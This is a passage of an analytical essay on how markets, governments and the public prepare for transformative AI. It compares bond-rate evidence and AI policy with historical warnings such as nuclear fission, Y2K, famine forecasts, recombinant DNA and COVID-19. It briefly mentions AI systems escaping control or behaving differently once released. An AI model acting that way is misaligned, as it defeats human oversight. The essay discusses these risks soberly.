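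The formula allows two very different readings of that number. Judged by its level, a rate of about 3 per cent is just what ordinary growth of 2 per cent would produce. But if the whole rise since 2022 came from a growing belief that AI would bring either extinction or enormous wealth within 30 years, investors would now put the chance of that at about one in three:

1 − *e*<sup>−0.0137 × 30</sup> ≈ 0.34.

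The rise has plenty of other causes. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that real rates jumped after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs and again after the United States and Iran went to war. Enna notes that rates briefly fell by about 0.09 points when the Treasury said it would buy back more long-term bonds.

### What bonds do when a new model comes out

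Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tried to separate the effect of AI from that of such events by looking at the weeks around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. A tariff or a war is unlikely to coincide with most of these releases. Interest rates should have risen if new models made investors expect faster growth or extinction, but they fell, at some maturities by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner, so it doesn't seem to reflect disappointment with the models.

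If the simple formula is right, investors came to expect either slower growth or a lower chance of extinction or unlimited wealth. With *γ* at 2, the fall would mean that expected yearly growth dropped by 0.049 points, or that the perceived yearly chance of one of those extreme outcomes dropped by 0.098 points. Faster AI progress would be an odd reason for either change, and economists have proposed other explanations for the fall.

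Inequality could lower interest rates even as AI speeds up the economy. If AI enriches people who own shares and impoverishes people who live on wages, the second group may want to save more in safe bonds. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent and the safe interest rate falls nearly to zero. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation* (2025) describes a different model, in which the expectation of transformative AI pushes rates up well before any breakthrough. Because reasonable assumptions can produce either result, the direction of interest rates can't by itself show what investors believe.

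In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), the economist Björkegren extended the comparison and found that rates fall around the release of closed models but rise around the release of open models, which anyone may download. This fits the inequality explanation, since open models may spread the gains more widely, but the two kinds of model also differ in other ways.

Howard Kung and his co-authors suggest in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that falling rates may not mean lower hopes for growth. Growth from AI would bring in more tax, which would make the government's debt safer and let it borrow more cheaply. But Andrews and Farboodi reported in an earlier version of their paper, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, that companies' borrowing costs also fell. Safer government debt wouldn't obviously cause that, although AI might make companies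 safer to lend to as well.

Another objection, made in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, is that "economic growth" is not really one thing. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) accepts an exception of this sort. If AI leads to new products that people badly want, an extra dollar could stay valuable however rich they become. For example, someone who expects a costly treatment in 2045 that adds 20 healthy years to life has a good reason to save for it. The exception doesn't apply to the risk of extinction, which would still raise interest rates.

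Andrews and Farboodi's evidence suggests that investors treat new AI models as important news for the whole economy. It can't show that investors are preparing for harm, and it is very weak evidence about the public, because wealthy investors have the most influence on prices.

### What governments have done

Governments have done less about AI than voters have asked for. Polls by the AI Policy Institute and AP-NORC found that clear majorities support federal oversight of AI and want it kept under human control. CFR's *The Coming AI Backlash* argues that Americans expect their government to keep dangerous products off the market. Yet when President Trump met technology executives in September 2026, Congress had passed no general law requiring AI companies to test their most powerful systems.

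The accord the executives signed at that meeting is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no penalty. The federal government had already moved away from compulsory rules. In January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI in court.

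Some states have gone further. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state's emergency office. It also protects whistleblowers. New York passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. These laws are real preparation because officials can learn of an accident before it happens again elsewhere. But California's law doesn't require companies to get approval before releasing a system, and neither law gives a state the means to stop an AI system that has escaped.

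Governments have prepared even less for job losses. Most American states pay unemployment benefit for at most 26 weeks, which may be long enough to find a similar job but not to learn a new profession. Local governments would have to deal with many of the consequences. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Most supported government oversight of AI, but many felt unprepared and too poorly informed to make decisions about it.

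### Salience, lobbying and the choice of remedy

Politicians may have done little because few voters would punish them for it. In the polls Puck and Jain reported in the spring of 2026, hardly any voters chose AI as one of their two main issues. Shortly before the November midterms, many more voters cared about limits on data centres, but much of that concern is about noise, electricity bills and land. These polls give little reason to think fear of powerful AI would decide many congressional races.

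Election results are a poor test of whether concern about AI changes how people vote. Voters who are worried about AI also care about prices and immigration, and their candidates may say the same thing about AI or nothing at all. Experiments can isolate one issue better. Battiston and colleagues cite work by Borwein and others that found workers threatened by automation did not turn to candidates who promised to protect them the way workers threatened by offshoring did. People may find it easier to blame a foreign factory or a politician who signed a trade deal than a computer program.

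Low public attention doesn't fully explain inaction, however, because legislatures pass many laws that voters hardly notice. Low attention also gives lobbyists more influence. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that organised business usually gets its way on technical questions while voters pay little attention, and often loses once they start to care. In August 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, announced a political fund of more than $100 million to back candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side, so AI companies don't all lobby for the same position.

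California's recent AI legislation is a rough test of whether lobbying works. In 2024 the state's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed the weaker law on publishing plans and reporting incidents, which Anthropic had endorsed. We would expect this if companies can block the rules they dislike most. But Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it covered models based on their size rather than how risky their uses were, and nobody can show what he would have done without the lobbying. The industry also loses sometimes. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal, popular with many technology companies, that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years.

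People who agree that the government should act may also disagree about what it should do. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, a temporary ban on more powerful AI lost most of its supporters when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. In Battiston's experiment, speeches changed how many people wanted the government to intervene, but no single type of intervention gained a clear majority. A politician who reads that 64 per cent want action on AI still doesn't know whether to propose a tax on robots, free training or a higher minimum wage, and each proposal would lose some of those supporters.

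Congress can act quickly when the remedy is obvious. In 2025 it made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The House passed the law 409 to 2. The victims were easy to identify, hardly anyone defended the practice, and the law did not regulate AI development.

Disagreement over remedies can explain the lack of a plan for mass unemployment, because economists and voters are divided about both the danger and the remedy. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of compulsory safety tests, which large majorities say they want, even if some would change their minds on hearing the cost. A better explanation for that failure is that companies follow the issue closely while voters do not. If that is right, federal rules on testing should become more likely when an accident makes AI a concern that voters raise unprompted. An accident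 would do much less to settle what the government owes workers who lose their jobs.

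## Earlier warnings about technology and how people prepared

Anyone can find a past warning that supports either dismissing or heeding warnings about AI, so it is safer to consider cases from both sides. Sceptics were wrong about nuclear energy, which Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, ridiculed as a source of power less than 12 years before an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima. More debatably, they were also wrong about the year-2000 computer fault. They were right to doubt predictions of famine, such as the American biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 claim that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve, and, also debatably, the fears about recombinant DNA. These cases are famous and well documented, but they aren't a random sample of past warnings, so they can't show how often such warnings come true.

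### Rutherford and Szilard

In a September 1933 talk about splitting atoms, Rutherford called hopes of getting power this way "the merest moonshine", according to a *Nature* report reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog. The public had heard of such hopes for years. *The Power of the Atom*, a 1923 newspaper article, mentions the idea that people might push a button instead of working for a living, and reports that Rutherford was doubtful. In 1932 his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split atoms by firing protons at them, and part of the press covered it sensationally, according to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*.

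Rutherford had a good reason for his doubt. Cockcroft and Walton's machine had to accelerate every proton, and nearly all of them missed, so it used far more energy than the few hits released. *Ernest Rutherford*, a collection of quotations, includes a fuller version of his remarks from the Calgary Daily Herald. He said that nobody could hope to obtain useful energy "in this way", and that the knowledge might have practical value some day, though there was "no indication of it yet". The newspaper's headline, "Power Flow From Atoms Impossible", overstated his claim, since he had ruled out only this method.

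The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford was well aware that people might one day release the atom's energy. Around 1930, Rutherford reportedly advised Maurice Hankey, a senior British official, to watch nuclear research because it might one day matter for the country's defence. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he also feared that people would release this energy before they had learned to live in peace.

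Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to London, read about the talk in The Times and disliked being told that something was impossible. Within weeks he had thought of a way round the problem. Neutrons, which physicists had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel them. If a nucleus hit by one neutron released two, those could hit two more nuclei, and the reaction would keep itself going without a machine. After 80 doublings, one reaction would become

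2<sup>80</sup> ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>,

which is about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

Szilard didn't know which element would behave like this, and he first suspected the wrong ones. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons could split uranium. Within months, several groups, including Szilard's, showed that the splitting released extra neutrons.

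The greatest expert in the field was therefore right about every method he knew, but someone later found another. An AI researcher who says that today's chatbots will never become superintelligent could likewise be right, and another kind of AI could still do so. But Szilard had only a hope until 1938. Many ingenious hopes in physics have led nowhere, and an outsider in 1933 could not have known that his was different.

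The public had no say in what followed, because physicists and then governments kept the work secret. California Curated's *Genetic Guardians* recounts that in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which Szilard helped to write, warning President Roosevelt that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port. The American government first granted $6,000, and began a large programme only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was practicable. The American and British governments feared that Germany would build one first, so they responded to the warning by building the weapon themselves, though Germany never came close. Officials who now justify faster AI development by the race with China are in a similar position, since they can't easily tell how far ahead or behind China is.

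Once physicists knew that uranium split, they could find out whether a chain reaction was possible by counting neutrons in a laboratory, but no single measurement would show whether an AI system could escape human control.

### The year-2000 fault

Early programmers saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits. A computer that read "00" as 1900 would miscalculate ages, debts and expiry dates. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) reports that in 1992 a 104-year-old American woman was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because she had been born in "88".

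Computer professionals raised the alarm about the Y2K bug, which many of them first noticed after a 1993 magazine article called "Doomsday 2000". Historian Zachary Loeb told NPR's *Y2K* (2024) that despite such alarming language, the professionals thought they could fix the problem if they got to work. Their campaign succeeded partly because others could pressure companies to act. By 1997 most audit firms had told clients that they could approve the accounts only if essential systems were safe. American companies also feared lawsuits.

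The research firm Forrester expected the Y2K bug to cause serious failures in essential systems at 300 of the world's largest corporations, according to Archives of IT. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as lifts and pumps, would fail. By early 1999 officials and specialists were predicting at most minor disruption, but a minority of the public still stored water and canned food.

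The United States spent about $100 billion on the problem, and estimates of worldwide spending range from $300 billion to $500 billion. Very little then went wrong. Thomas lists many small failures, such as a video shop that charged a customer $91,250 for a film recorded as a hundred years overdue. The most serious British failure he describes was in software that nine hospitals used to screen for Down's syndrome. It miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 of them wrong results. A botched repair caused one of the worst American failures, cutting the Pentagon off from satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

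Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money was wasted. He and Thomas both had reputations to defend, because Quiggin had said so publicly in 1999 and Thomas had led the accounting firm Deloitte's work on the fault. Quiggin would have repaired the few systems that could not be allowed to stop and left the others until they failed. He thinks organisations did much more because of how they assign blame. A manager who skipped the repairs would save some money if all went well but might face a lawsuit if it didn't. Repairing everything was safe either way, because the manager could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong.

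The quiet night can't settle this dispute. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the fault was dangerous and that it was trivial. If it was trivial, a quiet night was almost certain, say 99 per cent likely. If it was dangerous but people had repaired it well, a quiet night was also likely, say 95 per cent. Having seen a quiet night, this person should put the chance that the fault was dangerous at

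0.95 / (0.95 + 0.99) ≈ 0.49,

which is almost the 50 per cent they started with. If nobody had repaired anything, and a dangerous fault would then have left only a 10 per cent chance of a quiet night, the answer would be

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.99) ≈ 0.09.

The preparedness paradox arises when people make the second calculation in a situation that calls for the first. They see that no disaster came and forget that the preparations would have prevented it. Loeb says that when people do what a crisis requires, others often remember it "as being a joke", and Thomas complains that people now cite the year-2000 bug as a reason to ignore experts on climate change. But the paradox doesn't show that the preparations were necessary, because people could use it to defend a useless precaution just as well as a useful one, which is Quiggin's point about managers.

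Testing whether Y2K repairs were necessary requires evidence from places that did little or nothing to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did even less. Yet these countries had little more trouble than the United States. Quiggin considers this decisive, and he notes that small businesses that had done nothing were also mostly fine.

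The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem admits in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the lack of trouble abroad was surprising. It suggests that other countries did a lot of work in the last two months before 2000, that multinational companies had repaired systems there, and that staff were standing by to run them by hand. Late starters could also use tools that others had developed. Thomas reports that experts expected the cost of repairing a line of code to exceed $4 by 1998, but automation reduced it to a few pennies.

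He also cites figures suggesting that Italy's preparations were not so small. In 1999 it spent about $97 per telephone line, compared with about $195 in the United States. The number of telephone lines is a rough measure of how much technology a country had. These figures omit earlier years, when the Americans had already done much of their work, so the full gap was probably wider.

Quiggin replies that if waiting was so cheap, Australia should have waited too. This is a good argument for any one country but not for all of them, because somebody had to develop the tools and make suppliers correct their products. The comparison therefore suggests that many countries could safely have spent less, but it can't show what would have happened if nobody had acted.

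Tests made before 2000 are better evidence of the danger. In 1997 the carmaker Chrysler set the clocks at one of its plants forward to 31 December 1999, and the security system shut down and let nobody in or out. A Swedish nuclear reactor switched itself off in a similar test, although a reactor should do that when its computers malfunction. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 10 per cent used dates. Of those, 4 per cent, or about three controllers, had a fault, but Kraft would have had to stop a production line if any of them failed.

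Tests in late 1999 also showed that only about 0.001 per cent of embedded chips would fail, so the earlier forecast had been at least 2,000 times too high. I think both sides were partly right. The fault could have done serious damage in some important systems, but much of the checking of ordinary equipment was unnecessary.

The people who dealt with the Y2K bug had advantages that people worried about AI lack. They knew the date and how to repair the code, and they could test a system by changing its clock. IT Brew's *Why nothing happened during Y2K* (2025) identifies the deadline as the main advantage. Quiggin's policy of waiting for failures resembles the view of Daniel, the imaginary engineer who expects people to remove AI's faults one by one. Waiting works well for payroll software, because a company can correct the error and pay its staff a day late.

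### The famines that Ehrlich predicted

*The Population Bomb* opened with the words "The battle to feed all of humanity is over", according to the American Council on Science and Health's *'Population Bomb' Turns 50*. The book's author, Paul Ehrlich, knew a great deal about butterflies and ecology but was not an expert on farming. The book sold almost three million copies, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India*, and he became a frequent guest on American television.

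Ehrlich took exponential growth more seriously than most people did. The world's population was growing by about 2 per cent a year, which doubles it every 35 years. Economists ridiculed him for leaving out technological innovation, according to Cambridge University Press. The population did double, from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to 7 billion in 2011, but food production grew faster. The American plant scientist Norman Borlaug had bred wheat with larger kernels and shorter stems, and by 1980 yields had doubled in India and Pakistan, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Didn’t the First Earth Day’s Predictions Come True?*.

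Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026), a hostile article published after Ehrlich's death, reports that large famines killed 29.7 million people in the 1960s and 1.1 million in the 2010s, a fall of about 99 per cent after allowing for population growth. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Ehrlich, because much of the 1960s total comes from a Chinese famine that Mao's policies caused and that ended years before the book came out. Still, deaths fell, whereas Ehrlich had predicted a huge rise.

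The dates don't support defending Ehrlich with the preparedness paradox, by saying that his alarm led people to prevent the famines. Borlaug began his work in Mexico in the 1940s, and the country was exporting wheat by 1963, five years before Ehrlich's book appeared. Ehrlich had also ruled out this defence by writing that people would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". A better defence is that he was wrong about the date but right that there is a limit to how many people can be fed. Borlaug himself said that higher yields had only given humanity "a breathing space". That may be true, but this defence replaces the dated forecast that made Ehrlich famous with an undated one, which can never be proved wrong.

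Fear of overpopulation also led to harmful precautions. In 1976 India's government, which had suspended civil liberties, sterilised more than six million men, many of them under pressure or by force. Ehrlich's book was only one influence on that policy, and India had worried about its population long before. But the campaign was a precaution that itself did great harm, a possibility that Price's comparison with emergency rooms leaves out.

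Unlike people who now doubt the dangers of AI, Ehrlich's critics could check his claims against annual harvest figures and point to a remedy that was already working in Mexico. Innovation also allowed food production to keep up with population growth, the danger he had warned about. With AI, the danger would come from innovation itself, so faith in human ingenuity is less reassuring, although ingenuity may also produce better ways to control AI.

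### Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and insert it into bacteria, where it would multiply. Some feared that this recombinant DNA might, for example, give a common gut bacterium genes from a cancer-causing virus. Experts were the first to raise the alarm, because almost nobody outside the field knew about the work. After a conference in 1973, two of its chairs warned the American science academies in a letter that such molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public", according to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*.

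A committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg then asked scientists everywhere to stop the riskiest experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says everyone observed it. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with some lawyers and 16 journalists. They decided, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, issued such rules in 1976. The rules required more secure laboratories for experiments that seemed more dangerous, and banned a few experiments altogether.

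Publicity about recombinant DNA research made some people more worried. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held heated hearings and asked Harvard and MIT to suspend some of the work. A panel of local residents, none of them specialists in the research, studied the question for months and recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra precautions.

Meanwhile, scientists tested the danger. In one set of experiments, they exposed mice to bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse virus, and the mice rarely became infected. The institutes began relaxing the rules in 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed no special approval. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, had signed the call for a moratorium but came to regard it as a mistake.

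Sceptics can reasonably cite this case in their favour, because no epidemic came from the research. The preparedness paradox is less of an obstacle here than with the year-2000 fault, which passed in one night. Here, scientists removed most of the precautions in stages and did far more experiments without them, and nothing terrible happened. That is good evidence that the original danger from ordinary experiments was small. It doesn't make the moratorium foolish, since nobody knew this in 1974 and the pause lasted only about seven months.

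Asilomar, which some people see as a model for AI, took place under unusually favourable conditions. A few hundred scientists did the work, most of them depended on public grants, and the funder could punish anyone who broke the rules. They could keep bacteria in a sealed room and test them on animals. The organisers narrowed the agenda by leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering people. Commercial hopes already existed, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) points out, but the first products were years away. In 2026, when Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, he was addressing rivals with billions of dollars in revenue, and no funder could make them comply.

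### The readiness index and COVID-19

In October 2019, shortly before the first known cases of COVID-19, researchers published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on how ready they were for an epidemic. It covered prevention, detection, response, health care, compliance with international rules and general vulnerability. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second. Both went on to have high COVID-19 death rates compared with other rich countries.

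Early studies found that pandemic preparedness scores were a poor guide to COVID-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* reached this conclusion using deaths up to July 2020. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reports that the Global Health Security index failed most published tests, several of which found more deaths in countries rated better prepared.

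Part of this strange result came from timing and counting. The virus may have reached rich countries sooner because they have more air travel. They also have more old people, who were much more likely to die, and better records of causes of death. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the larger European Union countries and Britain at several dates. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020 and reversed to −0.55 by July 2021, when the scores could statistically account for about 30 per cent of the differences in death rates between these countries (0.55² ≈ 0.30).

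Excess mortality, the number of deaths above what would be normal for the time of year, is a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on testing. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* found that countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link was very weak from 2022 to 2024. Among countries at a similar level of economic development, the link was not statistically significant in most years. People may therefore have learned little from the score that they couldn't have guessed from a country's wealth.

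The index had some value, but it mainly measured whether a country had laws, laboratories and plans. It couldn't measure whether a president would follow the plan or whether people would believe him. Similarly, an AI company's written rule about when to stop training a dangerous system doesn't show whether the company will obey it once the condition is met and obeying means giving up revenue.

Experts had warned of a pandemic for years. Unlike people who warn about superintelligence, they could cite many past examples, but they could not say when the next one would come. Day and Dennis, in *How Firms Can Overcome the Paradox of Preparedness*, write that when a warning is credible but its timing is uncertain, organisations will most likely do nothing. They give Bill Gates's 2015 talk about the next pandemic as an example. Their paradox concerns inaction before a disaster and is different from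 the similarly named preparedness paradox.

### What historical cases can establish

The table compares the cases by three things that made preparation easier.

| Case | Was the date known? | Was there a known remedy? | Could people test the danger first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | No | No | Yes, in the laboratory from 1939 |
| Year-2000 fault | Yes, to the day | Yes | Yes, by changing a clock |
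| Famine | Ehrlich gave one, wrongly | Yes, better crops | Partly, from harvests |
| Recombinant DNA | No | Yes, secure laboratories | Yes, on animals |
| Pandemic | No | Partly | Partly, in exercises |
| Very powerful AI | No | Disputed | Partly, but a system may behave differently once released |

The Rutherford and Ehrlich cases show that neither a great scientist's dismissal nor a scientist's exponential curve settles what will happen. The cases also suggest that people prepare when there is a practical remedy and somebody can make others adopt it, as auditors could with the year-2000 fault and funders could with recombinant DNA. A deadline helped in the first case but wasn't necessary in the second. Two successes are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that people who want AI companies to take precautions should look for whoever can withhold something those companies need, such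 as insurance.

These cases don't show how likely the warnings about AI are to be right. Even if they were a random sample of past warnings, two correct out of four would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent. To estimate the rate, a historian would have to list every prominent warning from some period before looking up what happened, and then allow for the preparedness paradox.

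History also cannot show which of these cases AI resembles. People who think AI's failures will be small and easy to correct will compare it to the year-2000 fault, while people who think one failure could be final will compare it to the atomic bomb. They would have to settle that disagreement with evidence about AI before either comparison could help them.
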